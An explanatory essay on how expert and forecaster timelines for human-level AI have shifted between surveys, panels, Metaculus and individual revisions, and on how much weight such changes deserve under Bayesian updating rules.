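Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers between October 5 and 24, 2023, almost four times as many as in 2022. They asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts put the chance of each at 50%.

| Survey | HLMI date | HLMI horizon (years) | FAOL date | FAOL horizon (years) |
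|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| Change, 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 37% shorter | 48 years earlier | 35% shorter |

Respondents to both the HLMI and FAOL questions gave horizons a little over a third shorter than their counterparts had in 2022, even though their dates for the two milestones were 69 years apart. The change was 48 years for FAOL and only 13 for HLMI because FAOL started much further away. Different people answered each question, so this is close to finding the same change twice.

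The change in the FAOL date is smaller when measured from 2016. The date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so more than half of the 48-year drop only reversed that. (The 2016 date is 2136 in the journal version of the 2023 survey and 2138 in the original paper.) Grace and colleagues also compared the dates for 18 individual tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later, as had the dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople. The HLMI dates held steady from 2016 to 2022 and then moved sharply earlier, so they don't show that researchers had first become more skeptical on many other questions.

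Between 2022 and 2023, forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for 11. On average, they moved only one year earlier. The contrast with HLMI is smaller than it seems because most of the tasks were already expected soon. If a task was nine years away in mid-2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, it was less than seven years away by October 2023, which shortened the wait by about a quarter.

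Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024 and has announced the results. The subtitle of AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that dates moved earlier again. The announcement gives no new year for HLMI or FAOL, so the size of any shift is unclear. It also describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers up to that time, although the 2023 survey had about 1,200 more respondents.

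### Chance, new venues and new respondents

Grace and colleagues tested whether the change could be due to chance, but only for the half of respondents who named years instead of probabilities. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one they found would appear about once in 10,000 tries for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about once in 200 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Even the respondents who gave probabilities had a 34-year horizon, shorter than the 37 or 38 years of the whole 2022 sample.

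A change in the calculations explains almost none of the shift in forecasts. Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 survey's forecast for HLMI as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after improving their code and data cleaning, which is why both years are cited.

The choice of whom to invite could have mattered more, but it can explain at most about six years of the 48-year shift in the FAOL date. The 2022 survey went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal. If authors at the new venues had always expected AI sooner, the combined date would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. But 58% of the 2023 sample had published at the original two conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to everyone else's. For FAOL, the two groups' dates were about six years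 apart, and the combined date has to fall between them.

Different people also answered in the two years, even at the same conferences. Each survey goes to people who published in the previous year, and the team compared the groups as a whole without matching individuals' answers across years. Newcomers would have moved the date only if they expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. Among the 2023 respondents, neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts, although those comparisons used only a few hundred people.

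Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia did expect HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. But even if none of the 2022 respondents and all of the 2023 respondents had been in this group, the gap would account for only 11 of the 13 years. The gap may have been wider in 2022, as it was in 2016, but the actual change in the mix of respondents must also have been far smaller than a shift from none to all.

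With these explanations mostly ruled out, researchers' opinions most likely did change. The survey provides much less evidence about why. Grace and colleagues note that the year before the survey included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and governments' first steps toward regulation. They didn't test whether respondents were reacting to the technology, to the publicity or to one another.

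### New evidence, publicity or imitation

The forecasts for individual tasks suggest that researchers were reacting to progress in language models. In 2022, respondents had put folding laundry, writing simple Python programs and matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition all at about 2027. A year later, the dates for Python, the Putnam and writing a bestselling novel were among those that had moved earlier the most, while laundry was near the other end of the ranking. Language models had become much better at writing and programming, but they couldn't fold laundry. General excitement about AI should have affected the laundry date too.

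*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, takes the 13-year change to mean that researchers were as surprised by ChatGPT as everyone else. It adds that they revised cautiously, moving their forecast for when AI would write simple Python programs from 2027 to 2025, even though AI could arguably already do so at the time.

The surveys also asked how far each respondent's area had come. Grace and colleagues projected the 2023 answers forward and got a median of 19 years, or 2042, compared with 2056 from the 2016 answers, so researchers had also changed their view of their field's progress. The two sets of answers are seven years apart, though, so they can't show how much of the change came after ChatGPT.

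The survey also asked whether progress had sped up, and the answers barely changed. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 56% in 2022. But half of them had worked in their area for five years or more, so for a typical respondent the second half covered two or three years, and ChatGPT had been out for less than one. The question therefore covered too long a period to detect a reaction to ChatGPT.

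The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. If they had mainly been repeating the year's headlines, they should have become more worried as well, since both open letters were warnings. Publicity could still have affected the dates they gave by making some people think about the question for the first time.

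Imitation is the hardest explanation to test. Respondents answered privately, so they had no audience to please, but they could still have absorbed their colleagues' views. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". If most respondents had been copying what they thought was the consensus, more of them should have said they agreed with it. However, people can pick up an opinion from others and still think it is their own.

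The email invitations linked to earlier surveys, as AI Impacts explains in defending its methods, so some respondents may have imitated past answers. Anyone who copied the headline date would have answered about 2060, which would have made the change in the 2023 forecast smaller. A future survey could measure this effect by showing the previous result to a random half of respondents. Asking people why they chose their dates would also help to separate the three explanations.

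### A panel that answers more than once

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people each time, which avoids the problem of changing respondents. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had first asked the panel in the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century like electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium like agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

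Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times. The experts' average forecast rose from level 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25. Among individual participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one.

An increase of 0.20 is equivalent to one expert in five moving up a full level while the rest stayed put. That is a modest change for nine months in which AI improved quickly, although nobody can say how it would translate into years. The change looks larger when measured by the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the single most likely outcome, which grew from 38% to 53%. But many of those who switched may have changed their minds only slightly.

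People are more likely to quote the same wave's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' date is roughly 2057.

Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so they had to predict their colleagues' reaction as well as the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the others will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. Agreement could also come too early, if an impressive system convinced most of the panel without meeting the definition.

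That definition is strict. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also can't cost more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. People could reasonably dispute for years whether a system had met the standard in every occupation. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes the milestone differently, as beating the best human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

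Only the impact question was repeated from the first wave, so the 2050 date has no earlier answer to compare it with. It can't show whether the panel's expectations about AGI had moved earlier or later since 2025.

### Metaculus and the fall from fifty years

The sharpest reported drop in timelines comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast there put AGI 50 years away "as recently as 2020", and the caption to its chart describes a fall from 50 years to five in four years. If these figures are right, the forecast time to AGI shrank by 90%, while the surveyed researchers' forecast time to HLMI shrank by 37%.

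| Date of forecast | 50% date for AGI | Horizon (years) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 | 80,000 Hours |
| 2023 | 2039 | 16 | Grace and colleagues |
| January 2025 | 2031 | 6 | Grace and colleagues |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 | 80,000 Hours |

The first row is the least reliable. The article's text calls the forecast a median, while the caption calls it a mean, and the two could be decades apart. The number also conflicts with Scott Alexander's account in Asterisk, which put Metaculus's 2020 forecast in the late 2030s, less than 20 years away.

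Both accounts could be accurate if they refer to different Metaculus questions. One is about "weakly general" AI, and the other is about general AI and has harder conditions. 80,000 Hours describes the harder question, which has four conditions, including robotic abilities. Alexander's date might belong to the easier one. The 50-year figure needs to be checked against Metaculus's own record for the harder question before anyone relies on it.

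If the 50-year figure is correct, ChatGPT can't explain most of the fall in the Metaculus forecast. The 2039 date appears in a discussion of forecasts from a literature review published in January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. In that case, the forecast had probably already fallen by 31 of the 39 years between 2070 and 2031. Metaculus forecasters would have made most of that change while the machine-learning authors' date was still 2060.

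The forecast has also moved later. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the date for a 50% chance went from 2031 to 2033, and the date for a 25% chance went from 2027 to 2029. AI progress didn't slow down in those months, and Todd found that almost everyone underestimated it over the 18 months to October 2026. The robotics condition may partly explain the later dates, since a forecaster could be impressed by what AI does on a computer and still expect robots to take longer.

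80,000 Hours thinks this definition may be too strict in one way and too loose in another. It includes robotics, which makes it harder to meet than a standard based only on remote work. But it doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The nearly 2,000 forecasts behind this chart came mostly from people who aren't AI researchers, though 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. The chart's drop from 50 years to five therefore shouldn't be attributed to AI experts.

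Two other groups show how much the choice of forecasters can matter. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the same definition as Metaculus. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Part of this gap of almost two decades may be a response to new evidence, since Samotsvety had also moved its own dates considerably earlier since 2022. The rest comes from a difference between the groups, because Samotsvety had studied AI much more closely than the superforecasters had.

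### Cotra's revision and the updates of November 2026

Individual forecasters are easier to follow because the person stays the same, though most who revise their forecasts publish neither a model's result nor a personal judgment. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy put a 50% chance of transformative AI at 2052. Two years later, Cotra's personal median was 2040, according to a comparison of forecasts by Grace and colleagues. Some of the drop, from 32 years away to 18, may reflect the difference between a model's result and a personal judgment.

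Cotra published the new date in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, so it is another sign that some people who followed the field closely revised their forecasts before the surveyed researchers did. The revision also went against Platt's law, the idea that forecasts always place advanced AI about thirty years away. Under that law, Cotra's date should have moved later, to about 2054.

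METR prompted the latest revisions in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts earlier. They work at the AI Futures Project and had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They calculate that if METR is right, the speedup due to AI is five months ahead of that scenario.

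Their forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. This milestone should come well before HLMI, which includes physical work, so their date can't be directly compared with the 2023 survey's 2047 forecast for HLMI.

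*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who reconsidered their timelines after the same report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Unlike the 2023 survey's respondents, they gave a reason for revising. But they were reacting to a single estimate, and most of them follow one another's work, so it is hard to tell how much they also influenced each other.

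Some researchers inside AI companies describe revising their forecasts more slowly, as progress repeatedly surprised them. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of those companies. Chan wrote that the speed of progress kept being surprising "no matter how often I update my predictions". This is direct evidence of someone revising because of the technology, but the signatories chose to support a call for tools to control its pace, so they may have been more struck by that pace than their colleagues. Mowshowitz's post also has a section on the many skeptics whom METR's report didn't persuade.

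## How much weight a change in expert forecasts deserves

METR's report led some well-known forecasters to expect automated AI research in 2027, while many skeptics didn't change their minds. Readers who can't judge the technical arguments still have to decide whether to change their own forecasts because so many experts have changed theirs.

### Strong evidence, guesswork or a rough guide

Some people take the revisions as a sign that human-level AI, or something beyond it, is close. In the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) put an expert's admission of error next to the prediction that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Croxton's reason is that AI is speeding up research, which could start a runaway loop.

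Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, make a more careful version of the argument. They think it "strengthens the signal" that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They don't endorse any date, and they warn that all the methods have significant limitations.

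The economist Robin Hanson thinks we should put very little trust in the usual survey answers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he accepted that AI researchers tend to say 40 or 50 years, but pointed out that they give very different dates when someone rewords the question. He also cited psychological research suggesting that people who think about something abstract and distant become too confident in simple theories and neglect messy details. He saw nothing special about the AI boom then under way, because people in earlier booms had also pointed to impressive demonstrations.

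The comparison with earlier booms is weaker now, because AI did not solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics during any of them. Hanson's point about wording still holds, but it is mainly an objection to the dates themselves rather than to changes in them. A badly worded question can still show that opinion has changed, provided that the wording distorts the answers equally each time, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy can still show that someone has lost weight. The objection to relying on changes in the dates is that people who make up an answer on the spot may be reporting their mood, which also changes.

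Scott Alexander writes in Asterisk that the forecasts are poor but still contain some information, which he considers an easy standard to meet. Anyone who thinks AI that beats humans at everything is more likely to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia is making a forecast. He also worries that people treat "we don't know" as permission to believe what they like. Some reason that because AI isn't definitely coming soon, it must be far off, and others reason the opposite way. A reader who adjusts the experts' forecasts for hype or excessive caution is replacing hundreds of people's judgments about those errors with one quick guess. Katja Grace and colleagues write of their own surveys that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting, but their predictions can still be one piece of the puzzle.

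Forecasts this rough can still matter for decisions. 80,000 Hours concludes that expert opinion neither rules out AGI arriving soon nor shows that it will, and compares the situation to boarding an airplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. A passenger should act on a 30% risk without waiting for a consensus, but the comparison doesn't show that 30% is the right number.

### The expected-belief rule

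Probability theory limits how far anyone should expect to change their mind. A rational forecaster's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Otherwise, they already have a reason to change their forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and is waiting for the results of an experiment. They give the experiment a 25% chance of success, which would raise their forecast to 70%, and a 75% chance of failure, which would lower it to 30%. Their average forecast after the experiment would be 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, which matches their current forecast. If they expected success to raise it to 90% instead, the average would be 45%, and they should forecast 45% now.

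The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this rule in an essay about people who become more worried about AI every time a better model comes out. He points out that people often misunderstand the rule as saying that nobody can predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper can be 99% sure that their confidence will rise. A 1% chance of a 99-point fall balances the 99% chance of a one-point rise.

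A belief can even be likely to move away from the truth for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them. They therefore estimate their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so a mile downstream. They will probably see no sign, which will raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

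The rule also means that people should see at most a 1/x chance that their probability for something will ever become x times as high. For example, someone who gives human-level AI by 2030 a 10% chance should see at most a 20% chance that they will ever raise that to 50%. Carlsmith broke this rule himself. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterward he more than doubled it, although he doubts that he had learned enough in between to justify the change. He thinks people in this position should just say "oops" and switch fully to the better number.

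### Whether to extrapolate the trend

Forecasts of human-level AI keep getting shorter, but if the forecasters have already used all the evidence they have, their next revision could go either way. Their past revisions were then responses to news, and the next news could lengthen their forecasts or shorten them. The trend alone would therefore not be a reason to shorten forecasts further now. Some people argue that it is, and Carlsmith mentions a tweet advising people to "just update all the way, bro", on the grounds that they will otherwise have to shorten their forecasts later.

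Even a long run of revisions in one direction is weak evidence that a forecaster is making a mistake. Suppose that each year, news has an 80% chance of moving a forecaster's average date one year earlier and a 20% chance of moving it four years later. The expected change is zero, so nobody can improve the forecast by anticipating the news. Yet the chance of four earlier dates in a row is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An observer who extrapolated from those four years would be ignoring the less likely but larger move to a later date.

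The rule strictly applies to probabilities and average dates, but surveys usually report medians, which can drift predictably. Each year that passes without human-level AI eliminates the earliest possible date, which by itself pushes the median later. A median that moves earlier despite this is slightly stronger evidence of new information than it seems.

Forecasts haven't moved steadily in one direction. Alexander describes an easier Metaculus question about general AI whose forecast date started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Forecasters then added back about 15 of those years, "for approximately no reason" in his view, before the date fell sharply again in 2022. Anyone who extrapolated the first fall would have got the direction of the next revision wrong. Forethought notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's and Ege Erdil's forecasts for automating remote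 jobs converged between 2023 and early 2026, as Kokotajlo's moved later and Erdil's moved earlier.

The argument for shortening further does work when a group has been slow to react to evidence it already has. AI researchers show signs of this. In 2022, they predicted future dates for things AI had already done. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. That was around four years later than in the 2023 survey, although AI had become much better at mathematics in the meantime. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the December 2024 survey.

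Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts underestimated it. By the end of 2025, he writes, he had corrected this, and his forecasts were more accurate after that. Shortening his newer forecasts to allow for his old habit would therefore correct the same mistake twice.

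If a group updates its forecasts too slowly, the size of the correction depends on how slow it is. Between 2022 and 2023, the surveyed researchers' estimate of the time until HLMI fell by 14 years, from 38 to 24. If, to pick an arbitrary fraction, that was only two-thirds of the change the evidence justified, the full change would have been 21 years, and the estimate should have been 17. Nobody has measured the real fraction. The recent errors also come largely from one period of unusually fast progress in a few areas, so they are weak evidence that researchers are always slow to update, or that they are slow about HLMI.

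### Augenblick and Rabin's test

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin devised a way to check whether people overreact or underreact to evidence without knowing what evidence they saw. It assumes that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something and becoming more certain.

*Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

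The forecaster waiting for the experiment starts at 40%, where the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The result will move the forecast to 70% or 30%, and either way the uncertainty will be 0.21, a fall of 0.03. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09 if the forecast rises to 70% (a 25% chance) and 0.1² = 0.01 if it drops to 30% (a 75% chance), so it also averages 0.03. Average movement always equals the average fall in uncertainty because, for a change from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). Under the expected-belief rule, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero.

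Now suppose another forecaster gives these five yearly estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2040.

| Year | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | (none) | 0.2100 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.0625 | 0.2275 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.0900 | 0.2275 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.0625 | 0.2400 |

The total movement is 0.305, but the uncertainty has risen by 0.03. Going straight from 30% to 40% would have produced a movement of only 0.01. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% should expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time the answer is known. This forecaster has already exceeded that, and the question is still open.

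That looks bad, but it could be chance. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.5, which would take 33 swings of this size. They suspect the true limit is a good deal lower. The test is more useful when it averages changes in many people's forecasts. As a rule of thumb, they want a total movement of at least 3, or about ten series like the one in the table.

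In a study of 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in the volunteers' uncertainty justified. Volunteers who moved their forecasts too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, so this seems to be a lasting habit. These volunteers mostly overreacted, which is a reason not to assume that forecasters are always slow to react.

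The test won't work on the best-known AI forecasts, because they are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however much they swing, could be likely for some rational forecaster. Swings in probabilities can be judged too large because probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%. Dates have no such limits. Someone who takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive in 2500 could rationally move their average date by decades. Alexander may be right that the Metaculus forecasters overreacted to GPT-3, but their dates alone can't prove it.

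A proper test on AI would need the same people to repeatedly give probabilities for an event with a fixed definition and deadline, such as HLMI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a three-year project that collects repeated probability forecasts, so the panel could supply such data. The test would also need many questions that depend on different news. If 264 panelists all react to the same nine months of AI progress, their answers are closer to one observation than to 264.

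With enough data, the test could also help settle whether AI experts are too slow to change their forecasts, because people who underreact show too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 series of forecasts by people who slightly underreact. Their test detected the problem 63% of the time, compared with 14% for a standard test of whether each change predicts the next. But their test is poor at detecting people who react correctly from a bad starting point, so experts could pass it and still be decades wrong about AI.

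### A reader with a 40-year horizon

Suppose a reader thinks HLMI is 40 years away, and then learns that the horizon in a survey of researchers has fallen from 38 years to 24. How far the reader should move depends on how reliable the change is and on how much of it the reader already knew about. The calculation here rests on several assumptions:

- The reader and the survey mean the same thing by HLMI.
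- The reader had already taken the old survey into account, so only the change is news.
- Changes count by proportion, so going from 40 years to 20 is as big a change as going from 20 to 10. This is what a logarithmic scale does, and it prevents a 14-year cut from making a 10-year horizon negative.
- Before the new survey, the reader thought the evidence was as likely to call for a longer horizon as for a shorter one.
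- The changes that evidence calls for, and the survey's errors, each follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the two are unrelated.
- The time between the surveys is short enough to ignore.

The reader's new horizon is then 40 × (24/38)^w. The weight w is s²/(s² + n²), where s is the typical size of the change that new evidence justifies and n is the typical size of the survey's error.

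| How the reader treats the change | Weight (w) | New horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise (n is zero) | 1 | 25.3 |
| Noisy (n equals s) | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Very noisy (n is twice s) | 0.2 | 36.5 |
| Based on evidence the reader has already counted | 0 | 40 |

In the first row, the reader ends up at 25.3 years rather than 24 because they started out slightly more skeptical than the researchers and still are. The last assumption makes little difference. More than a year passed between the surveys, so the researchers' forecast of 38 years would have dropped to about 37 even with no news. Allowing for that changes 25.3 to about 26.

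In the last row, the reader used ChatGPT when it came out, shortened their horizon to 40 years because of it, and believes the researchers were reacting to the same thing. From the survey, this reader learns how other people interpreted evidence they have already used, so shortening their horizon again would count that evidence twice. Most readers are probably somewhere in between, because researchers also know things that the public doesn't. A reader who had expected half of the survey's change, measured on the logarithmic scale, and who considers the survey noisy would move to 35.7 years.

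Double counting gets worse with several groups. A reader who treated three groups' reactions to ChatGPT as separate discoveries, and made the full cut for each, would shorten their horizon from 40 years to 10. This is a problem for Sarma and colleagues' argument that several independent methods agree. Agreement between a survey and a prediction market guards against a flaw in either method, but the people behind both follow the same AI news and could all misread it in the same way.

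### What to check when a forecast changes

Forecasts are most useful to compare when they answer the same question, because a forecaster can reach an earlier date just by choosing an easier milestone. Ajeya Cotra gave four reasons for moving her forecast from 2052 to 2040. By Alexander's count, one was a less demanding definition of transformative AI, and about one and a half were that GPT was more impressive than expected. The rest were corrections to other parts of her model, such as the cost of computing power. A reader whose definition hasn't changed should give weight to only part of that 12-year shift.

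It also helps if the same people answered both times, as in the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

When forecasters explain why they changed a forecast, readers can see which reasons are new to them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their reasons included results from three new models and a faster estimated growth rate for the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of how capable AI must be to reach the milestone. A reader who already knew about the new models could discount that reason and consider the others.

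When forecasters don't explain a revision, its timing can be misleading. Kokotajlo commented on Metaculus that famous AI releases often prompt people to revisit their forecasts, which they then change because they have thought harder, not because of the release.

A reason also carries more weight if the forecaster had thought the news unlikely. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because METR's figures implied that AI had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Under the expected-belief rule, a surprise like that can justify a big revision. But other forecasters were relying on the same METR report, so their revisions aren't independent evidence.

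A forecaster's revisions deserve more weight if their past predictions were accurate. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before, but their advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. No such record exists for human-level AI, so readers have to judge forecasters by their shorter-term predictions. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast will be easy to check because its deadline is less than 13 months away.
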